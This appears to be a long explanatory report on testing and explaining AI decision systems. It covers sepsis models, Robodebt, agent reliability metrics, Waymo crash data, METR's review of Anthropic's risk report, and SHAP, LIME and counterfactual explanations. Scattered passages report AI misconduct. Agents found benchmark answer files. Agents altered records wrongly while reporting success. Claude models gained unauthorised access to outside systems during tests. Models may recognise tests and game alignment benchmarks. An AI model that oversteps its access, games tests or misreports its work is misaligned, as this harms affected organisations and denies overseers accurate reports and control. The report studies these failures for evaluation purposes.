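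The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. This may be because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in people who are already very ill.

Epic has since released a second version of its sepsis model, which performs much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems and reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, but also low precision, many alerts and large differences between institutions. It recommends that each institution test the model locally.

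The model makes many predictions during a hospital stay, so the new version's measured performance depends on whether testers score each stay or each prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* scored it once per stay and found an AUC of 0.86 and a precision of 14.5 percent, almost the same precision as the invented fraud model. Scoring every prediction separately lowered the AUC to 0.62 and the precision to about 4 percent, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. Both sets of figures are correct. A nurse deciding whether to interrupt other work for an alert needs to know the 4 percent figure, although a vendor would naturally quote the AUC of 0.86.

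### When a statistical error becomes a legal wrong

A doctor can check a bad alert by examining the patient before acting on it. Two governments skipped this kind of check and treated the output of a calculation as proof that someone owed money or had committed fraud. Neither government needed machine learning to do this.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, spread people's yearly incomes evenly across fortnights and compared these averages with the earnings they had reported. But benefits depended on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Someone who earned A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13, would have a yearly income of A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight for which she had truthfully reported no earnings, and would demand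 repayment unless she could show otherwise.

The average is arithmetically correct, but it is not evidence of what she earned in any particular fortnight, which the law required the agency to know. In November 2019, the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement with the victims in 2021, he said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this from roughly 381,000 of them.

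Michigan's MIDAS system, which left Brian Russell bankrupt, went further by making findings of fraud. From October 2013, it looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. It sent claimants a questionnaire and could find fraud without any staff member looking at the case. The state then demanded the benefits back, with penalties of up to four times the amount. When the unemployment agency later reviewed 22,427 of these automatic findings, it reversed 93 percent of them, which gives a precision of 7 percent, less than half that of the hypothetical fraud model.

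A discrepancy between two records can justify an investigation, but it does not establish fraud, which requires intent. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages from the state for taking their property without due process. The same error rate can therefore be tolerable in a system that selects cases for investigation and unlawful in one that decides them. A test result is incomplete unless it specifies which task the system will perform.

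### Agents that succeed only some of the time

The loan model always gives the same output for the same inputs, but an agent, which works through a sequence of model calls, searches and tool uses, may not. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline's customer-service agent that receives the same request and policy each time, yet approves a refund on three of five attempts and refuses it on the other two. An average success rate would not reveal this inconsistency. The Princeton researchers therefore propose twelve metrics in four dimensions, derived from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

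| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same types of action, take them in the same order, and use similar resources |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, data formats change, or users word their instructions differently |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a combined score for both |
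| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24. They ran each task five times, tried five rewordings of it, and made tools fail at random. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

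The outcome consistency score for a single task depends on the agent's success rate p. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives the score, 1 − 4p(1 − p), which simplifies to (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds on 80 percent of its attempts scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. The overall score is the average over all tasks.

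Two agents that both succeed 80 percent of the time can therefore have very different scores. An agent that always solves the same eight tasks out of ten and always fails the other two scores 1, while an agent that solves each task on four attempts out of five scores 0.36. An operator could give staff the two tasks that the first agent fails and trust it with the rest, but would have to check everything the second agent did.

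An earlier version of the metric scored every task with mixed results 0, so four successes out of five counted the same as two. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* credits four outside readers with spotting the mistake.

With the corrected formula, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 across the 15 agents. Accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 percent, but overall reliability, the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent ranks third in reliability. Most agents handled tool failures well, but their sensitivity to rewording varied widely. Recent models are better calibrated, but on GAIA their confidence does not distinguish successes from failures noticeably better than that of earlier models. The same model can also behave very differently on different tasks. Princeton University's *Agent: GPT-5.5* lists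 consistency scores of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in capability have brought only small gains in reliability. Their evidence for low consistency is good, but the comparison of the two trends depends on how they built the reliability score. The agent with 16.7 percent accuracy already has a reliability of 0.69, partly because the score gives credit for consistent failure, so later models have little room to improve. Consistency also cannot stay low as accuracy approaches 100 percent. An agent that succeeds on 97 percent of all attempts must have a consistency score of at least 0.88, however its failures are distributed. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

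Agents have also introduced a new form of leakage, because they can look for the answers. Some agents in the Princeton study had access to a folder containing the correct answers to GAIA, and others went directly to websites that host them. The researchers blocked these routes before publishing their final results. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 faulty tasks and 20 that allowed shortcuts in a benchmark where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. Accuracy remained high on the corrected version, with one agent reaching 100 percent.

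The same study applied four of the Princeton metrics to five agents running on models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The agents succeeded on 93 percent of attempts, but their average stated confidence was 32.1 percent, and none seemed better than chance at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones. This fits poorly with the finding that calibration has improved, and suggests that an agent's confidence on one kind of task poorly predicts its confidence on another. An operator who planned to send only low-confidence cases to staff would have sent them most of the correct ones.

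### Repeated runs of newer models

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 newer models on 507 business tasks, such as processing refunds and updating insurance claims, and ran each task 20 times. An attempt passed only if the agent left the right records in the right state and changed nothing else.

| Model | Success on a single attempt | Tasks completed on all 20 attempts |
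|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 succeed at almost the same rate on a single attempt, but Astra succeeded on all 20 attempts at well over twice as many tasks. If Astra had a 58.3 percent chance of success on every task, it would have completed only about one task in 50,000 on all 20 attempts. Its successes come mostly from tasks it can do dependably. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, completed 89 percent of tasks at least once but only 11 percent every time, so a demonstration showing only its best attempt would greatly overstate its reliability.

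Newer models still differ in how consistently they succeed. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 36, but Astra earned them in all five runs on 15 tasks and Opus on only 9. Claude Fable 5.1 varied most from run to run on individual tasks, but its benchmark average hardly changed because the better and worse runs cancelled out. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them every time.

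A person whose case an agent decides usually gets one run, so the single-attempt rate is the best estimate of her chance of a correct decision. Consistency also matters to her, because if it is low, someone with identical facts may get the opposite answer, and the operator cannot easily work out which kinds of case to keep away from the agent. Counting the agent's own reports of success can also miss errors. On average, about a tenth of the failures that Li and colleagues analysed were cases where the agent had changed a record incorrectly, sometimes while reporting that it had finished the job.

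No general standard exists for how consistent an agent must be before an organisation lets it make decisions about people. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that testers set a minimum for each metric before the runs begin and report the metrics separately instead of combining them into one score. Setting the minimums first seems sensible, since an organisation that chooses them after seeing the results can always find some that its agent meets.

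## Showing that a system with learned components is safe

A system can meet every minimum for accuracy and consistency and still do serious harm, because reliability concerns whether a system does its job, and the job itself may be dangerous. If a welfare agency programs a system to stop payments whenever a document is missing from a file, and the system always does so, it is perfectly reliable but will leave some people unable to pay their rent. Conversely, a driverless car that fails to start one morning in five is unreliable, but it cannot run anyone over when it does not start.

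Harm can also occur when every part seems to work. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, which a language model presents as current and a technician then follows. They also cite experiments in which agents delegated work to other agents. In some hierarchies, longer chains of delegation led to more unauthorised actions even as the agents completed more tasks, so a test that measured only completion would have shown an improvement.

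### Hazard, severity and risk

Safety engineers work backwards from the harm. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a car approaching a crossing without having detected the cyclist on it. Severity is how bad the harm would be, and risk combines severity with the probability that the harm occurs.

Average performance metrics leave out the severity of errors. Suppose an agency's system underpays 1,000 claimants by $5 each and wrongly stops payments to 10 others, who each lose $900 a month for three months. Underpayment is 100 times as common, but it costs claimants $5,000 in total, while the stopped payments cost them $27,000 and are far more likely to lead to eviction. Because an eviction has no agreed monetary value, engineers often sort hazards by severity and set a maximum probability for each category.

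### The safety case and the missing specification

A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable for a particular use in a particular environment. British regulators have long required one for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. For a driverless shuttle on a university campus, the main claim might be that the shuttle exposes people on its route to no more than an agreed level of risk. To support this, the developers would have to argue that they have found the important hazards, that the shuttle detects pedestrians in time to stop, and that it stops safely if a sensor fails. A critic can then challenge a particular step, for example by pointing out that the argument does not cover rain because the team tested detection only in dry weather.

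Conventional safety-critical software suits this format because its developers begin with written requirements. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) explains that developers refine these requirements at each stage and verify that the system meets them. An engineer can require the shuttle's brakes to stop it within a certain distance on wet asphalt, and then measure the distance. But nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like in terms of pixels, so developers train a model to recognise one, repeating rounds of training and testing until its performance is satisfactory. McDermid and colleagues wrote in 2021 that existing standards gave no basis for assuring systems built this way. A specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, followed in 2024, but no standard can supply a definition of a pedestrian against which to verify the model.

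In practice, the data take the place of the specification. A developer can require the model to detect 99.9 percent of the pedestrians in a test set, but if the set contains nobody in a wheelchair, the requirement does not cover wheelchair users. Testers also cannot assume that the model will treat similar inputs alike. McDermid and colleagues note that noise too faint for a person to see can make some image-recognition systems misclassify an object. Developers must also decide which errors matter more. They may accept that a car sometimes brakes for a picture of a person on the side of a bus, if this means it misses fewer real people.

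### How much testing rare failures require

Without a specification, developers depend heavily on testing, and the worst failures are often too rare for tests to find. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. The probability that it passes them all is (1 − p)^n. If it does, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p for which this probability is 0.05, because a system with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing every trial. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

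If an agency's agent has handled 300 cases without wrongly stopping anyone's payments, the agency can be 95 percent confident only that the error rate is below 1 percent. At 100,000 cases a year, that would still allow up to 1,000 wrongful stops annually. The agency would need 30,000 cases without an error to bring the bound down to one in 10,000.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Road crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that the death rate for driverless cars is no higher, a developer would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death (3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸)). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Fortune (2016) reported that no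 developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

Even a much safer car would probably fail this test. If driverless cars killed half as often as human drivers, they would still cause an average of 1.5 deaths over 275 million miles, with only a 22 percent chance of causing none. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety with respect to deaths and injuries.

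### What 271 million driverless miles establish

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has driven almost that far on public roads without a human driver. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered about 271 million such miles in five metropolitan areas, with or without passengers. Waymo compares the number of crashes they have had, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its published percentages and differences imply roughly the following counts.

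| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,026 | 185 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 435 | 78 | 82% |

This is strong evidence about serious crashes. Three is a small number and could be partly luck, but if Waymo's true average over this distance were 8, the chance of three or fewer would be less than 5 percent. Even an average of 8 would be 86 percent below the human figure.

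Some independent support also comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, which studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. But the study ends in 2024, and Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) notes that in Austin, the fourth city studied, Waymo crashed more often than human drivers did.

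The evidence about deaths is much weaker. At the national rate from the RAND calculation, human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 271 million miles, too few for a useful comparison. The national rate may also be too high a benchmark. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads, and city driving generally involves fewer deaths per mile than rural driving. With a lower benchmark, a useful comparison would require even more miles.

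Another complication is that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). A human-driven car always has at least one occupant who could be injured, and an empty car has none, so comparing injuries makes Waymo look somewhat safer than it is. The effect is probably modest, because airbag deployments fell by the same percentage as injuries.

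Total crashes can also rise even when the rate per mile is low. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet expanded, but the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor (Enrico, 2026, *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*).

Waymo's total mileage also combines driving by many versions of its software, and results for one version may not hold for the next. Cars that share software do not fail independently, so one faulty update could affect the whole fleet at once. Waymo's record therefore supports the claim that its service has been much safer than average human driving where it operates, but it provides little evidence about a major new version, a city with heavy snow or another company's cars.

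### Limiting harm when correctness is unproven

Developers can rarely prove that a learned component will be right, so a safety case usually depends on limiting the damage when the component is wrong. One way is to restrict the conditions in which the system operates. Waymo limits where its cars drive, and a lender could use its model only for small loans to applicants like those in its test data.

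Such restrictions have to hold in practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed one incident, which happened in January 2026 and came to light only in August.

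A fallback mode puts the system into a less dangerous state when something goes wrong. A car can pull over, although stopping on a railway crossing would be worse than driving on. For a welfare agency, the safer state is usually to keep paying while staff investigate. Under Robodebt, the agency instead demanded repayment unless people could show that they owed nothing. A fallback also works only if something detects the problem, and an agent that is equally confident in its right and wrong answers cannot reliably detect its own errors.

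Adding checks can help, but only to the extent that they are independent. If a model makes a dangerous error in one case out of 100 and a second model overlooks one in 100 of those errors, a dangerous error goes undetected in only one case in 10,000. But if the second model shares the first one's weaknesses and overlooks half of the errors, one goes undetected in every 200 cases. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that agents running on the same model often fail together. They recommend limiting an agent's permissions and adding checks that it cannot waive, such as a fixed rule that no payment stops without a caseworker's approval. Operators must also monitor the checks. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic did not notice for eleven months that there was a gap in a classifier that was part of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse.

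People can stop a system only if they have the time, information and authority to do so. A car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour covers 33 metres in the two seconds a remote operator might need to react. A caseworker who has to review 400 flagged claims in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. She has the authority to overrule the system, but will probably approve most of what it proposes.

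### What explanations can add

Explanations can show developers what to test, although they cannot show how often a system fails. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, mention an image classifier that may mistake a dog for a wolf because there is snow in the picture. If nearly all the wolves in the test set stand in snow, the classifier will still score well. An explanation that points to the snow gives testers a reason to collect pictures of wolves on grass and dogs in snow.

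Explanations are more useful for finding faults in a safety case than for proving it right. Evidence that a model relies on snow is a definite reason to distrust it, but finding sensible features behind ten outputs doesn't establish what the model will do on the eleventh. McDermid and colleagues warn that people may trust a system too much if an interpretation of its behaviour is presented as more rigorous or complete than it is. They also want developers to explain their own choices, for instance by showing that the training data cover every type of road junction in the country where a car will drive.

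Beaudouin and colleagues point out that a driver supervising a car needs to know only that it has not recognised a cyclist, so that she can brake. After an accident, an investigator needs more detail to find out why the car did not slow down, and whether that detail is available depends on what its event recorder stored.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Some developers of general-purpose models, on which many agents run, now publish documents that resemble safety cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The section makes eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.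 Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

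A safety case can legitimately rest on limited capability, just as a shuttle may be safe because it cannot go faster than walking pace. But this argument weakens as models become more capable, and the reviewers did not find the rest of the case strong enough to replace it. METR also examined the report's section on automated AI research, this time with extensive access to internal data. In the resulting *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

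Better evidence may be hard to get. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that a model may do well on alignment benchmarks because its training taught it to game them. Running more tests would not solve this problem, because the 3/n bound assumes that a system behaves in use as it did in the trials, and a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in use.

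## What explanation methods reveal about a single decision

Tests show how often a system is wrong, but a person refused a loan wants to know what happened in her own case. The lender can explain this more easily if it uses a model that people can read directly. If the model is opaque, the lender has to rely on a post-hoc explanation, which software computes from outside the model after the model produces its output.

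### Models that people can read

A points scorecard is one of the simplest readable models. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) gives one for predicting loan default, with conditions and points that an algorithm learned from data.

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Total interest received on the loan is high | 5 |
| Total payment is low | 5 |
| The last payment was long ago | 2 |
| The last payment was small | 2 |
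| The borrower's income is high | 1 |
| The loan is recent | 1 |
| Outstanding principal is low | 1 |

A loan with at least 11 of the 17 points counts as a likely default. Anyone who reads the card can check the sum and see two oddities that would be hard to find in a large neural network. First, every condition except income describes a loan that the lender has already made, so a lender might use the card to monitor existing loans but could not use it to decide on new applications. Second, a high income counts against the borrower, which would surprise most loan officers.

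Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use readable models for serious decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must differ from the model in some cases. If it agrees with the model on 90 percent of applicants, it is wrong about the other 10 percent, and a refused applicant cannot tell which group she is in.

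An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still be wrong about how the model produces them. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that someone will be rearrested. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so the fitted model could rely on race even if COMPAS does not.

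Complicated models also leave more room for clerical errors. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and if staff make an error entering each one 1 percent of the time, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one (1 − 0.99^130). Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based on age, sex and past offences, was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

### What a readable model costs in accuracy

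Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns such as income. When Rudin helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more from reading the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

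Studies of lending only partly support this. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) compared three models on loans from Lending Club, a US peer-to-peer lender. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.665, and XGBoost, an opaque method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, had 0.669. An explainable boosting machine, a readable model that learns a separate curve for each input and adds them together, sometimes with terms for pairs of inputs, did best at 0.674. Schwartz and colleagues did not try hard to optimise any of the three, so such small differences mean little, but the opaque model had no clear advantage.

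*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) reports a large gap on a dataset of Taiwanese borrowers, where logistic regression trailed XGBoost by about 0.056 in AUC. If each model were given 1,000 pairs of borrowers, one who defaulted and one who repaid, XGBoost would correctly rank the defaulter as riskier in about 56 more pairs. *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025) also finds that methods combining many trees consistently outperform logistic regression and single decision trees.

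More flexible readable models recover some of the lost accuracy. The model in Krishnamoorthy's *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) comes within 0.014 AUC of the best opaque models on average across 40 datasets, 16 of them synthetic, with roughly 14 to 28 times fewer components for a person to inspect. But the readable model in *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) matches or beats XGBoost on only 3 datasets and loses on 11. Results outside lending vary too. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which readable models were slightly less accurate, and a public policy study that found no direct trade-off between readability and accuracy.

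Rudin is therefore right that a readable model need not be less accurate, but a lender cannot assume that its own readable model will be as accurate as an opaque one. Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. This deals with the problem well, because others could then judge whether the gain in accuracy is worth the loss of clarity.

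Combining the two types of model has a less obvious drawback, which is that the readable part can account for less of some people's predictions than others'. Kanziga and colleagues add an opaque correction to a logistic regression and calculate what share of each prediction comes from the readable part. Only 6.3 percent of the Taiwanese borrowers they tested had predictions that were at least 90 percent readable. They also used the method to predict who had a bank account in East African data. The share of people whose predictions were less than 70 percent readable was 32 percentage points higher among those with no more than primary education than among those with secondary education. So the people who might find it hardest to challenge a decision would also get the weakest explanations.

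Górski notes that financial institutions often prefer simple models because their staff find them easier to work with. But readable models are much harder to build for photographs or free text than for tables, and many lenders already use opaque ones. When a lender uses an opaque model, a refused applicant depends on post-hoc methods to explain the decision.

### Dividing the prediction among the inputs

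The best-known post-hoc method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a group's earnings among its members. In the invented loan case, the inputs are the members, and they divide the gap between the applicant's predicted probability of default and the average for all applicants. Schwartz and colleagues give the formula for input j:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S) ]

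F is the set of all inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out j. f(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The software usually calculates it by filling in the unknown inputs with values from other applicants and averaging the model's outputs. The first bracket is the share of all orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when j also becomes known.

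Suppose the software's average prediction is 0.10. It predicts 0.18 given only the applicant's two missed payments, 0.12 given only her income, and 0.23 given both. The two inputs can be added in either order, and each order has a weight of one half.

| Order | Added by missed payments | Added by income |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments first | 0.18 − 0.10 = 0.08 | 0.23 − 0.18 = 0.05 |
| Income first | 0.23 − 0.12 = 0.11 | 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02 |
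| Average (Shapley value) | 0.095 | 0.035 |

The two values sum to 0.13, the gap between 0.23 and 0.10, so missed payments account for about 73 percent of it. With 20 inputs, an exact calculation would require more than a million combinations of known inputs, so in practice the software approximates the values or uses shortcuts that work for particular types of model.

The applicant cannot learn from the Shapley values what would have got her the loan. Without any missed payments, the lender's logistic regression would have given her a prediction of about 0.12, not the 0.135 she would get by subtracting the Shapley value for missed payments (0.095) from her prediction of 0.23. The gap is small here, but it can be much larger in a complicated model, because a Shapley value averages over situations that may be nothing like hers.

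### Fitting a line, or finding the nearest approval

LIME, another common method, approximates the model near one applicant. It generates similar applicants, runs the lender's model on them and fits a simple model, usually linear, to the results. For people with the applicant's income and one, two or three missed payments, the lender's model gives 0.17, 0.23 and 0.30. A straight line fitted to these points rises by 0.065 per missed payment, and that slope is the explanation. In practice, LIME would also vary income and give more weight to the generated applicants most like her.

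The line is accurate only near her own case. At zero missed payments it gives about 0.10, while the model gives 0.12. The line would fit much worse if the model's output jumped sharply at the second missed payment. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) notes that LIME's approximation is accurate only where the boundary between approval and refusal is roughly straight.

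A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision, in this case one missed payment instead of two. This is easier to understand than a Shapley value, and the lender can check it by running the model once.

But a higher income might also have got her the loan, and the lender chooses which counterfactual to send. A lender that wanted to avoid questions about the credit bureau's data could always mention income. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds that even outsiders with considerable access to the system may be unable to distinguish such a selective choice from ordinary variation in the method's output. Publishing the procedure does not fully solve the problem, because outsiders cannot confirm that the lender followed it or considered the alternatives.

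Huang and Grote propose letting applicants test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. If the bureau had added a stranger's missed payment to the applicant's file, she could enter only the one payment she knows she missed and see that the model would have approved her. This seems better than asking the lender to guess which counterfactual she needs.

### Why explanations of the same decision disagree

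The three methods give different results for the applicant: 0.095 for her missed payments together, 0.065 for each additional missed payment, and approval if she had missed one fewer. These results are compatible because each method measures something different. A more serious problem is that a single method can give incompatible impressions of the same decision, depending on how the analyst sets it up.

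Shapley values depend on the baseline, the group whose average prediction serves as the starting point. The lender could compare the applicant with all applicants, with people with her income, or with people who also missed two payments. If income and missed payments are unrelated among applicants, the results are as follows.

| Compared with | Average prediction | Missed payments | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
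| All applicants | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.035 |
| Applicants with her income | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Applicants with two missed payments | 0.18 | 0 | 0.05 |

Depending on the baseline, the lender could truthfully tell her that missed payments account for most, all or none of the gap, even though the model, her data and the refusal are the same each time. An attribution is therefore incomplete without its baseline, just as "ten centimetres taller" is incomplete without saying taller than whom.

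Correlated inputs cause another kind of disagreement. Schwartz and colleagues warn that when two inputs are highly correlated, SHAP may divide the credit between them, or give one a positive value and the other a negative one. If the lender's model also used late fees, which rise with missed payments, late fees and missed payments might each seem less important than income even if together they decided the case. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes how this can hide discrimination, because a protected characteristic such as race shares its credit with inputs that stand in for it. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. It recommends attributing the result to groups of inputs instead, and proves that this can work.

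Kanziga and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which small changes to the data or the sampling procedure materially altered the results of SHAP and LIME. An organisation can also manipulate these methods because they use only a model's inputs and outputs. It could run a harmless model when the explanation software tests the system and a biased one on real applicants.

Explanations of an opaque model's decisions are hard to check because there is usually no agreed correct explanation to compare them with. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, suggest looking for agreement between different explanation methods, much as scientists trust a measurement more when several independent instruments confirm it. But they add that the methods may all agree and still be wrong, for example because they share a weakness, so they first require each method to give consistent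 results across closely related cases. This test identifies methods that deserve little trust, though a method can pass it and still be consistently wrong.

### No better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more fundamental limit. When a user wants to know whether raising one input would raise or lower the model's output, SHAP and a related method, Integrated Gradients, cannot guarantee a better answer than random guessing. This result applies to sufficiently flexible classes of models, including neural networks of moderate size.

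The theorem applies to any method that is "complete" and "linear". Completeness means that the attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline average, as 0.095 and 0.035 sum to 0.13. Linearity means that if the model adds up separate effects, each input's attribution depends only on its own effect. People often cite both properties as reasons to trust SHAP.

A model with a single input shows why completeness causes trouble. Suppose a model uses only income to predict risk, and an applicant's prediction and the average prediction are both 0.10. Completeness requires income's attribution to equal the difference between them, which is 0, whether a small raise would sharply reduce her predicted risk, sharply increase it or leave it unchanged. The attribution compares her with the baseline, so it does not show how the model responds to small changes in her income.

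Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this by showing how to construct a model with any given attribution and any given behaviour near the applicant. They then treat the user's guess as a statistical test with a sensitivity and a specificity. If the test uses only the attribution, its worst-case specificity is at most 1 minus its worst-case sensitivity, so random guessing could do equally well.

The researchers also ran experiments, because a worst-case theorem might matter little if such models never occurred in practice. They trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets and used the attributions to predict whether increasing or decreasing an input would raise the output more. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. On tabular data, simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, including LIME, could do better. On images, every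 method they tried was comparable to guessing.

Despite this result, Shapley values still correctly divide the gap from the baseline. The theorem also does not cover linear models, which are too simple to behave so differently for different inputs. In the lender's logistic regression, a positive weight on missed payments means that another missed payment always increases the predicted risk. For a flexible model, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again, as many times as the question requires. To do that, the applicant needs access to the model or help from someone who has it.

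### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

An applicant who thinks the lender made a mistake needs more than a prediction of how the model would respond to a raise. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) ask whether explanations can establish that a particular decision was wrong. They judge the decision by the lender's own standard. For example, if the lender refuses everyone whose probability of default exceeds 0.20, a refusal is wrong when the true probability for people with the applicant's real features is below 0.20.

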